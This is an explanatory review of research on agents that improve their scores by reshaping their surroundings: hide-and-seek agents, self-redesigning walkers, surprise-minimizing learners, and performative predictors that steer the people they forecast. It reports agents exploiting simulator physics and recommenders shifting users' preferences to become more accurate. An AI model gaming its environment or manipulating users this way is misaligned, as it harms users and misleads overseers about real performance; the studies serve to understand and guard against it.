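The extra turns could still be worthwhile in a real game, because the player doesn't have to stop and wait. At medium speed a piece takes about 4.5 seconds to fall down the full screen. Keypresses made while it is high up use time that would pass anyway, but the same presses near the bottom might make the player miss the intended gap. How much the player loses by taking an epistemic action therefore depends on what else they could do in that time.

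Kirsh and Maglio compare making an extra rotation with shopping for a camera. The economist George Stigler showed in 1961 that a buyer should keep visiting shops until the expected saving from one more visit only just justifies the trip. The value of an extra rotation is harder to calculate because it depends on what the player is thinking at that moment. An observer would have to know how the player chooses where to place a piece.

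### Choosing between memory and the outside world

Psychologists call it *cognitive offloading* when people use their surroundings to reduce mental work, as when someone does a sum on paper. People seem to do this even when they could easily rely on memory. Maglio and Kirsh cite an experiment by Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) in which people arranged blocks. Instead of remembering the scene, they tended to look again just before each action for the one detail they needed, apparently because looking takes less effort than remembering.

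When looking something up becomes harder, people should rely more on memory. Gray and Fu (2000) studied people setting a video recorder under several conditions. As Maglio and colleagues summarise the results, people routinely traded time against accuracy, and how they did so depended on the layout of the task. If so, people have no fixed preference for memory or the outside world, and a designer could shift which one they use by changing how long it takes to get the information.

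Offloading can also leave a mental skill undeveloped, which would show only when the aid is gone. In the mental-rotation tests, players could not turn the pieces on the screen, and even very experienced Tetris players still took longer when the angle was larger. Kirsh and Maglio contrast this with Tarr and Pinker (1989), who found that people with a great deal of practice at judging turned shapes took nearly the same time at every angle. Tetris players may not develop this ability because the game always gives them a key that turns the piece. If so, they are like earthworms in damp soil, which have little to gain from a better kidney.

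This is only a suggestion, because the comparison is between different people doing different tasks. Kirsh and Maglio add that the test itself may be responsible, since players might form a more complete picture of a piece when they can watch it for longer. A direct test would be to train two groups, one with unlimited turns and one with only the turns that placement requires, and then have both play the restricted game.

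### Programs that keep their kitchens tidy

Turning a Tetris piece helps a player for a second at most, but a cook who always returns the glasses to the same cupboard can benefit for years. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, asked whether programs could gain from habits like this. He pointed out that people created many of the regularities that researchers usually assume a learning program will find. People did this to make planning and learning easier, he noted, and a program could impose order for the same reason. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, made this case for any agent that deals with the same surroundings over a long period.

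Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, proposed programs that adapt their environments to themselves, which they called *stabilization*. Their program FixPoint learned to enforce stability. Stabilization differs slightly from what Lee and colleagues' model learner does. That learner slows down changes that would happen without it, whereas a cook who stabilizes a kitchen mostly has to clean up their own mess.

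*Case-Based Reasoning for Deployment Transportation Planning* (Hammond, 1994) describes how stabilization fits into Runner, a program that makes coffee and breakfast in a simulated kitchen. Runner reuses stored plans and chooses each step based on what it sees. It can recognise the kitchen from just a countertop and a white wall. If it sees a box of filters after it has started making coffee, it reaches for the box. A plan like this runs smoothly only if the objects it needs are in the right places.

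Runner therefore has *policies*, goals it always holds. One of Hammond's examples, "Glasses should be in the cupboard", keeps an object's location stable. Another, "Always have money on hand", maintains a supply. Runner acts on a policy only when its surroundings require it, for instance when a glass is on the counter.

A stable environment can save a program work. The program needs fewer ways of carrying out each plan because it faces fewer situations, and it can stop checking conditions that always hold. Hammond notes that checking can take more effort than it is worth. He was experimenting with a version of Runner that would add a condition to its checks after a plan failed and drop conditions that repeatedly proved true.

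An invented example compares these savings with the work of enforcement. Suppose putting a knife back in its drawer takes 3 seconds, and finding one left somewhere else takes an extra 20. Putting it back is worthwhile if the chance of needing it again, before anything else moves it, is above 3/20, or 15%. Suppose also that checking the drawer before cooking takes 1 second, and starting without a knife wastes 30. Checking is worthwhile only if the knife is missing more than one time in 30. A program that nearly always puts the knife back can therefore skip the check too, and the time this saves may justify putting the knife back even when the time saved on searching would not.

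An agent can also do too much enforcement. A cook who will need a knife again in a minute may as well leave it on the board, and it is fine if a tool used once a year takes 20 seconds to find. Hammond describes a trade-off between standardising the surroundings and making plans flexible. A planner that can cope with objects being in different places has less reason to tidy up. In one of his examples, Runner used the same plan to get an object from a cabinet one day and from a counter the next.

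Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, show more exactly how much less a cook needs to think in a well-kept kitchen. Their program Toast simulates a short-order cook. Each ingredient goes through a fixed series of states, as when an egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and then to burnt if it is left too long. At each moment Toast picks an ingredient that it has begun to cook and looks up the one action that will move it to its next state. If the action needs a clean spoon and all the spoons are dirty, Toast washes one first.

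Toast keeps no plan and no record of what it has done, because it can see when an egg has been broken. Agre and Horswill prove that this is enough for a kitchen with one ingredient and its tools. A tool that the cook can always wash without affecting anything else is equivalent to a tool that cleans itself. A self-cleaning tool never affects what the cook should do next, so the decision depends only on the egg, which has only one possible next step. They then extend the approach to kitchens with several ingredients.

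Toast does less planning but more cleaning up. In a sample run, it makes an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, sets the table and cleans up, spending the last dozen of its roughly 50 actions cleaning tools and turning off burners. Some equipment, such as a bowl of batter or a burner under a pan, also stays occupied for a while. Agre and Horswill observe that cooks usually avoid complicated scheduling by owning enough bowls and pans.

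These programs show that stabilization can make planning simpler, but they are weaker evidence about when an optimizer will choose it. Agre and Horswill built the washing-up rule into Toast, so Toast did not have to discover that clean tools would help. For Runner, Hammond lists sequences of 400 to 500 actions but no comparison of kitchens with and without enforced policies. FixPoint is better evidence on this question because it learned its enforcement.

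Tidying and learning can also become dependent on each other. A program that enforces a condition will keep finding it true, and if it learns as Hammond describes, it will stop checking. Its plan then works only while the enforcement continues. Such a program could do very well in its own kitchen but fail in one where another cook leaves the knives out, until enough failures taught it to check the drawer again.

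## Simulated agents that build shelters and redesign their bodies

Toast washed its spoons because Agre and Horswill gave it a rule for doing so. A reinforcement learning agent starts without such rules, so if it learns to tidy or build, that is because doing so led to more reward. The best-known example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the players could move objects but received no direct reward for doing so.

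### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes the hide-and-seek game that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built at the AI company OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved among randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Players could grab objects, move them and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step, the hiders received a reward of +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Any player that strayed too far from the play area received −10. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers could not move and neither team received rewards.

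The two teams learned by playing each other, and their strategies appeared in this order:

| Strategy | What the players did | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders fled and seekers followed | From the start |
| Shelters | Hiders locked boxes together or against walls | About 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers moved a ramp to the shelter and jumped in | About 100 million |
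| Ramp defence | Hiders first locked the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before sheltering | Later |

The rules made building attractive. Hiders gave up no reward by building during the first 96 steps, and a shelter could then keep them hidden for the remaining 144. Staying hidden for all of those steps earned 2 points more per step than being seen, or 288 more per game. The locks also let the hiders keep the benefit to themselves, which Lee and colleagues' stabilizers had to do to gain a lasting advantage.

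Each team's construction changed the other's task. In Kirsh's graph, a shelter removes the seekers' routes to the hiders, a ramp opens a new one, and locking the ramp far away closes it again. Seekers who were shut out could chase as well as before, but they could no longer find anyone that way. The hiders' building also gave the seekers a reason to use tools, since moving a ramp was pointless until there were shelters to jump into.

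The agents needed enough training as well as an incentive. The standard version learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, while versions with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defence. Hiders also never built shelters when there were no walls and only one player on each side. They instead ran away carrying boxes as shields, perhaps because one hider could not close off an open space in time.

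A variant with food shows more clearly when building is worthwhile. Hiders could eat only while hidden, and each piece of food reappeared somewhere in a central square after they ate it. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, hiders learned to enclose it after about 15 billion steps of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, they needed about 45 billion steps. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

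The hiders' skills did not transfer well to a new task, building a shelter around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues found that trained players learned it slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended with the same reward.

### Building within the rules and exploiting the physics

Building a shelter counts as redesigning the task, because the hiders really are out of sight. Box surfing is harder to classify. The simulator let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and ride it forward. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted forts but not box surfing. The seekers did find the hiders, so the score was accurate, but they used a movement that would be impossible outside the simulator.

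Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the play area, screened by boxes, and players exploit other inaccuracies in the physics. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment. Correcting the simulator and letting the agents play again could separate these cases from ordinary building, because shelters would still work and box surfing would not. None of these players could tamper with the calculation of reward.

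Agents can also behave unexpectedly when nothing is faulty. In another variant, seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost reward when the seekers collected it. During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, which the rules and the physics both allowed. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

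### The same game with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both run by a model pretrained on large amounts of data. The agents saw only generated images of the scene and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they wrote notes on what had worked, for use in later rounds. Hiders built shelters by round 4, and seekers used ramps to cross walls by round 10, within about 50 games.

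The abstract mentions the four rounds alongside the millions that reinforcement learning needed, but these figures do not measure relative efficiency, as the main text acknowledges. The 2019 agents had to discover that ramps help with walls, whereas the new agents started with general knowledge of tools and had to work out how to use them in this world. The result comes from one recorded run, and the new agents improved through notes instead of reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that an agent that knows what objects are for can find a useful change with very little trial and error.

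### Walkers that change their legs

In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let simulated walkers change each dimension of their legs by up to 75% while learning to walk. Ha combined the leg dimensions and the policy's parameters in a single list of numbers. In each generation, the learning algorithm tried 192 variations of the list, ran each 16 times and adjusted the list towards those that scored best.

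These are average scores over ten training runs. They are comparable only within a row.

| Walker | Fixed body | Changeable body | Changeable body, with a bonus for small legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs | 3,139 | 5,267 | – |
| Two legs, gentle ground | 345 | 354 | 330 |
| Two legs, obstacles and pits | 300 | 326 | 312 |

The four-legged walker grew longer, thinner legs and scored 68% more. The two-legged walker on gentle ground had less room to improve. It developed spring-like legs and hopped. Among obstacles, the walker that could change its body scored above 300 in nine out of ten runs, compared with five out of ten for the walker with a fixed body.

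Changing the body also made the skill easier to learn. In one run on the obstacle course, the walker with a changeable body solved the task in under 1,400 generations, while the one with a fixed body needed nearly 4,600.

Ha then made large legs less profitable by multiplying the reward by

1 + log(original leg area / new leg area)

On gentle ground, the legs shrank to 8% of their original area. If the logarithm is natural, the bonus multiplies the reward by about 3.5 for legs that small. In the run that Ha describes in detail, the walker's ordinary score fell from 359 to 323, but its score with the bonus would have risen from about 760 to 1,140. Among obstacles, the legs had 95% of their original area without the bonus and 27% with it. They could not shrink further because the walker still had to get over the obstacles. The walker with these smaller legs still scored slightly more on average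 than the one with the original body.

### Is a body part of the agent?

Changing the body can be described as improving skill, because between runs the learning algorithm can change the legs and the policy but not the ground. It can also be described as changing the environment, and Ha's program stores the leg dimensions as environment settings. During a run, the policy has to work with whatever legs it has, just as it has to work with the ground.

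The algorithm does not depend on this distinction. If Ha had put the height of the obstacles in the list, the algorithm would presumably have lowered them, and a higher score would no longer have meant better walking. Whether the method produced a better walker or an easier course therefore depended on which numbers the designer allowed it to change. The 75% limit mattered for a similar reason. Ha notes that without it the method can produce unrealistic designs.

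### Agents rewarded for a predictable world

Hiders and walkers had a task to do. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was for encountering familiar situations. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, and its reward at time *t* is

*r*ₜ = log *p*(*s*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the current state of the world and *p* is the probability given to it by a simple model fitted to the states seen earlier in the same game. Suppose the model treats each square of a Tetris board separately, and one square has been empty 90% of the time. Finding it empty again earns log 0.9, or −0.11, and finding it full earns log 0.1, or −2.30. The agent does best in the long run by reaching a set of states that keep recurring.

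In Tetris, clearing rows keeps the board familiar. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost. It did as well as an agent penalized for losing, possibly because SMiRL gives feedback at every step. Agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles and played worse over time.

SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to stop a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. In a simulated haunted house, an agent learned to search for doors to a room its pursuers couldn't enter, which meant more surprise at first but less later. It found the room only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring.

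Only some of these agents reshape their environment. The Tetris player changes the board, but the Doom player only moves out of the way and the haunted-house agent moves somewhere safer. Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather, but this was not an experiment. Their Tetris games provide better evidence of construction. When they gave the model a picture of a chosen board at the start, such as a checkerboard, the agent arranged pieces to resemble it.

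The same reward can be added to an ordinary one. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this in an energy simulation, and energy use became steadier.

### The dark room

An agent that seeks only to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, empty room and stay there. Defenders of the theory that living things minimize surprise reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that evolution and learning give animals expectations about things like food and water, so most would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. Bruineberg and colleagues add that a bat might not find it surprising.

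This reply does not work for basic SMiRL. Its model is trained only on the current game, so if the agent stays in an empty room, the model soon predicts only that room. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL may find trivial solutions in static worlds, and they deliberately chose games in which disruptions occur even if the agent does nothing.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the objection in two small worlds. The surprise-minimizing agent stood still in an unchanging maze. In a field of butterflies moving at random, it caught the butterflies, which removed the source of the disorder. A surprise-seeking agent reached the goal in the maze but left the butterflies alone.

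Hugessen and colleagues then trained an agent that chose between the two aims before each game. It learned to prefer whichever aim made the variety of states differ most from what random actions produced. This agent consistently reached the goal in the maze.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave language model agents in simulated household tasks a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would see next. The agents came to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

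Much of the problem came from how the learning algorithm processed the reward. It compared attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. When every attempt failed, nearly all the spread could come from the prediction rewards. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 then have the same effect as rewards ten times as large, so shrinking the prediction reward does not help. When Wang removed only the division, a model that had fallen to about 1% success reached 52%, but it did no better than a model trained the same way without the prediction reward.

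### Builders in 2026

Agents have more trouble changing their surroundings when the surroundings also change on their own. In *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents move over a grid and alter one cell at a time to bring the local density of filled cells to a target. They learned to approach the target when the grid was passive, but succeeded only partly or not at all when the cells followed their own rules. An agent in an unstable world may therefore have more reason to intervene, but its changes may be less likely to last.

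Many newer building agents don't face a choice between building and practising, because building is the skill they are learning. *Learning to Build* (2026) trains an agent to assemble stable structures that reach given targets, and *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments* (2026) uses one robot to place a block while another steadies the free end. In *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (2026), a robot does move blocks to bridge gaps on the way to a goal, but it plans these moves instead of learning them by trial and error.

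In *EnvHarness* (2026), one agent redesigns a task so that another can learn from it. The designer can change the starting state, block actions, alter their consequences and filter what the learner sees. These changes cover much of Kirsh's graph. The designer has no access to the reward, and the learner's success is still measured on the original benchmark.

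## Predictors that move the people they predict

SMiRL agents earned reward when their surroundings were predictable, and the one that played Tetris earned it by keeping the board clear. Similarly, a program that predicts what people will do scores well when its forecasts come true. If people respond to the forecasts, the program can raise its score by changing people as well as by modeling them more accurately.

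### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to have trouble repaying and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions are self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

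Economists discussed this problem long before machine learning existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still come true, and Herbert Simon reached the same result for elections. Suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote if the polls forecast 0% and 60% if they forecast 100%, with the vote rising linearly in between. A forecast of 50% then produces a vote of 50%. At least one accurate forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

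Machine learning normally assumes that the population stays the same whatever the program predicts. Training looks for the settings θ that give the lowest average *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(θ) for the population as it becomes once a model with settings θ is in use, and judge the model by its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on the population *D*(θ)

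They illustrate this with a biased coin that responds to forecasts. Some coins lean towards heads and others lean equally towards tails. For a coin that leans towards heads, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ. Here μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is how strongly the forecast moves it. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. With both μ and ε set to 0.2, three models compare as follows:

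| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads once the model is in use | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any forecasts | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining starts with a forecast of 70%, which moves the coin to 74%. A model fitted to the new results forecasts 74%, which moves the coin to 74.8%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model that forecasts 75% *performatively stable*, because it is the best fit to the population it creates. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population doesn't respond too strongly.

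The model with the lowest loss, however, forecasts 83% for a coin that lands heads 77% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate for the coin as it is, but also makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this model, because each round fits only the data the previous round produced.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two ways of doing well. If φ is the model in use today, the performative risk of a new model θ is

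PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's average loss on today's population. The bracketed term is the change in its loss when the population moves in response. Lowering the loss on today's population is *learning*, a form of skill improvement. Moving people so that the bracketed term becomes negative is *steering*, a form of environment reshaping. The equation is simple arithmetic, but it shows that a low final loss could come from either source.

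A hypothetical video service has 50 fans, who nearly always watch the same kind of video, and 50 samplers, whose choices vary. The service predicts whether each viewer will watch a suggested video. It could keep its current program, switch to one that predicts samplers' choices better, or switch to one that makes such poor suggestions to samplers that most of them leave.

| | Current program | Better predictor | Steering program |
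|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on fans | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors on samplers | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Fans as a share of viewers afterwards | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Errors on today's population | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Change from moving the population | 0 | 0 | −16 points |
| Errors after deployment | 25% | 20% | 14% |

The steering program ends up with the fewest errors, although it predicts samplers worse than the current program does and predicts fans no better. Testing all three programs on the original mix of viewers would reveal the problem, because the steering program makes the most errors on that mix. This applies the test of undoing a change and measuring again to an audience. To run it, the company must have kept a sample of viewers whom the program has not influenced.

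The error rate also doesn't count the viewers lost through steering. For fans to make up 90% of the audience, about 44 of the original 100 viewers have to leave. A company that earns money from each viewer would lose far more from this than it gained in accuracy, so whether it has a reason to steer this way depends on what it measures. It might do better to turn samplers into fans, which would make its audience easier to predict without making it smaller.

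### How far can a firm steer?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change the people who use its service. Take one change the firm could make to its algorithm. For each user, measure how different their behaviour would be with and without the change, and average this over all users. *Performative power* is the largest average that any available change can produce:

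*P* = max over changes *f* of the average over users *u* of dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))

Here *z*(*u*) is the user's present data, *z*_f(*u*) is what the data would be after change *f*, and dist is a measure of difference that the investigator chooses. If dist is 1 for a viewer who leaves and 0 for one who stays, the video service's performative power is at least 0.44.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that takes its own influence into account can gain at most a constant multiplied by its performative power, *P*, compared with ordinary training on existing data. A firm with no performative power can therefore gain only by learning, not by steering. It is like a small wheat farm that has to accept the market price, whereas a monopoly can set its own.

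In their mathematical model of a market, performative power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its predictions to each person. It falls when people have alternatives. Two competing firms are enough to bring it to zero if their services are perfect substitutes, though few real platforms are that easy to replace.

How a firm chooses its model also matters. If the firm trains a model on past records, the model can improve only by learning, because it has not yet affected anyone in those records. If the firm tries several versions on real users and keeps the one that scores best, the improvement can also come from steering those users, even if nobody at the firm intends it.

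### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection of this kind can make a program steer the people it predicts. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a program's data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a crash-prediction program warns a driver, who brakes and avoids the collision. Snow on the roads is not an example, because it would fall regardless of the program.

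They wanted to know when a learner would exploit such shifts against its designer's wishes. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive if the task is too hard, so they built two very simple "unit tests" in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. A learner that takes the next step into account therefore benefits from this prediction whenever that variance is above 0.25. A learner fails the test if it makes these deliberately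 bad predictions.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the last round, defecting now earns ½ more than cooperating. But a learner that always defects earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperating counted as a failure because it meant giving up reward now to create a better situation later.

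Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it scores them, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. The loss and reward functions stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests. Failures became more common with more learners and with more frequent selection.

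Each learner still adjusted itself based on its immediate results. But a learner that happened to cooperate created better conditions for itself, so it tended to score higher at selection. The outer process copied it without any learner having to look ahead.

More surprisingly, population-based training caused failures even when it selected after every step, so that its time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Suppose everyone is cooperating and earning 0. A learner that switches to defecting earns ½ once, and selection copies it. From the next round on, its own previous defection lowers its reward to −½, which puts it near the bottom, where selection can replace it with a cooperator. A learner's current behaviour is correlated with its previous behaviour, so even a single step's reward partly reflects the effects of how it behaves.

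Krueger and colleagues tested these two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer process that summed rewards over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. This supports the explanation that selection over longer periods can reveal the incentive.

To isolate the other explanation, Krueger and colleagues used *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer process. A Q-learner that usually repeats its last move mostly receives the rewards for repeated defection (−½) and repeated cooperation (0), so cooperating can look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when they gave it a particular first memory and starting position, but it shows that setting a learner to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will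 act that way.

Their remedy was *context swapping*, which keeps moving learners between copies of the environment. A learner that improves its surroundings then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In Lee and colleagues' model, builders gained a lasting advantage only if they could keep the benefit to themselves, which context swapping prevents. It reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

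### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a simple simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the program chooses an article for the top position and the user clicks on something. The program learns to predict the click. Users also change in two ways:

- Their loyalty goes up or down according to how much they like the top article, so some types visit more often and others drift away.
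- Their interest in the topic of the top article always increases. This imitates the finding that people are more inclined to believe a story they have seen before.

Either change can make prediction easier for the program. An audience with only one type of user is easier to predict than a mixed one, and a user becomes easier to predict after coming to prefer whatever the program usually shows.

The team ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps, and 20 without it. Each trial used 20 learners. With selection, the learners became accurate sooner. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

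Greater accuracy might itself cause more change in users, so Krueger and colleagues also compared equally accurate programs. Above 60% accuracy, the programs trained with selection had changed their users more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they had changed their users less. A program apparently had to be fairly good at predicting users before it could benefit from changing them.

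Context swapping did not work here. It had little effect on how far users shifted under population-based training, and without that training it mostly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site became different from one another, so a program that had adapted to one audience could be badly suited to the next. In the unit tests, by contrast, the same behaviour was best in every copy.

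In all these experiments, the loss or reward function already contained the incentive to change the surroundings, and a change in the training procedure exposed it. An engineer who adds population-based training to save time could therefore change how a program affects its users without changing its objective. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how a program pursues the goal set by its performance measure. They add that the problem can arise whenever training uses human feedback, as it does for many chatbots, because a program can please people by changing what they want.

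Hiding the incentive to change users' preferences would not necessarily protect users either, because it would not give the program an incentive to preserve those preferences. In the simulation, users' interests shifted even without selection, because the rules made users respond to whatever they saw.

### Changing people makes them harder to learn about

A program that influences people also influences the data it learns from. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on a sample of people will work on the whole population if both groups can react to its predictions. Their example is a company that tests a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers act in ways that make the predictions come true and other drivers act in ways that make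 them false, so the app looks reliable in the test but fails after the wider release.

Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much a model's error in the population can exceed its error in the sample. Part of the limit depends on the share of people in the sample who react. In their example, this part grows with the square root of that share, so it doubles when four times as many people react. If reactions are strong enough, it also grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning reliably from it. For the strongest guarantee, they recommend using the original model and treating later rounds as evidence of how strongly people will react.

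One example of the trade-off comes from job centres in Germany, which have a limited number of training places and may offer them to the job seekers they expect to stay unemployed longest. If the training works, those people find jobs and the predictions turn out wrong. The data are a 2% sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017.

One calculation follows 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature. Rodemann and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that a model retrained on these people would have a loss in the whole population at most 0.3 higher than in training. Nearly all of that allowance, 0.29, is for the 3% who changed. This is not a strong guarantee, because a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a total loss of only 0.69. (The formula in the paper's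 own proof also gives larger numbers than its appendix does: about 0.9 for the people who changed and 0.2 for sampling error, instead of 0.29 and 0.02.)

A second calculation simulated job centres that trained the people with the highest predicted risk, from the top 1% to the top 50%, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The upper limit on the error rose with the share of people trained. With the constants in the appendix, the part of the limit due to changing people is 56 times the square root of that share, which is 5.6 at 1% and about 40 at 50%. But the model's loss cannot exceed about 5.3 for any person, so the limit is higher than the worst possible result at every share simulated.

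The job-seeker study shows that the mathematical guarantee gets weaker as a job centre helps more people, but not that predictions get worse. The records contain no past predictions, so nobody can tell which of the 1,816 changes a prediction would have caused. Rodemann and colleagues present the study only as an illustration.

The trade-off also seems to contradict the simulated news site, where programs that changed their users more could also predict them well, but the two studies make different assumptions about the direction of change. Rodemann and colleagues allow people to react in any way, however inconvenient for the program, whereas selection on the news site favoured programs that made users more predictable. Changing people makes learning less reliable for a program that cannot predict their reactions, much as Bruineberg and colleagues' fast learner was at a disadvantage in a maze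 that its own steps kept changing. A program that successfully steers people towards being predictable may avoid that problem.

### Do real platforms steer their users?

There is good evidence that platforms can influence what people do. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the arrangement of results matters, using a browser extension they made that randomly rearranged people's search results. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

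Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the search page also showed advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66%. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but the participants made too few Bing searches for a precise estimate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine the Google results with assumed figures for where a rival shopping site gets its visitors, and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

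This experiment measured performative power, not steering by a learning algorithm, because the researchers chose the changes and the extension made them at random. A changed click is also a much smaller effect than a new interest or opinion, since the same person may click differently the next day if the original order is restored.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a working platform, involving a temporary campaign that was part of a content moderation effort for the public good. Users remained more engaged with the platform after the campaign ended. The proposed explanation is that the campaign changed what users did and the recommender learned from their new behaviour. The evidence for this includes changes in which categories of content appeared in users' feeds. A live recommender can therefore turn a brief change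 in users' behaviour into a lasting one.

However, the campaign, not the recommender, started the change. More engagement also doesn't mean that users became easier to predict. The recommender may have discovered interests they already had, which would be learning. The study suggests that platforms could use similar campaigns to find out what users would like.

Neither experiment tests whether a recommender has learned to make its users more predictable. Hardt and colleagues say only that firms that rely on prediction may find greater predictability worth pursuing.

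### How much do the simulations assume?

A sceptic could object that the simulated users change because they were programmed to. Krueger and colleagues state that shifts occur on their news site "by construction", and call the site an extremely crude representation of reality. Each time a program shows a user an article on some topic, the user becomes more interested in that topic, and users never get bored. The results also hold only if the audience starts out roughly balanced and loyalty changes faster than interests.

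*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore a recommendation on purpose, to stop their preferences from drifting too far. It extends earlier work in which users always consume whatever the system recommends. In the model, these users consume less as a result, but in some situations they are still better off. If real users behave like this, simulations of users who accept every recommendation will exaggerate how far a recommender can shift their preferences.

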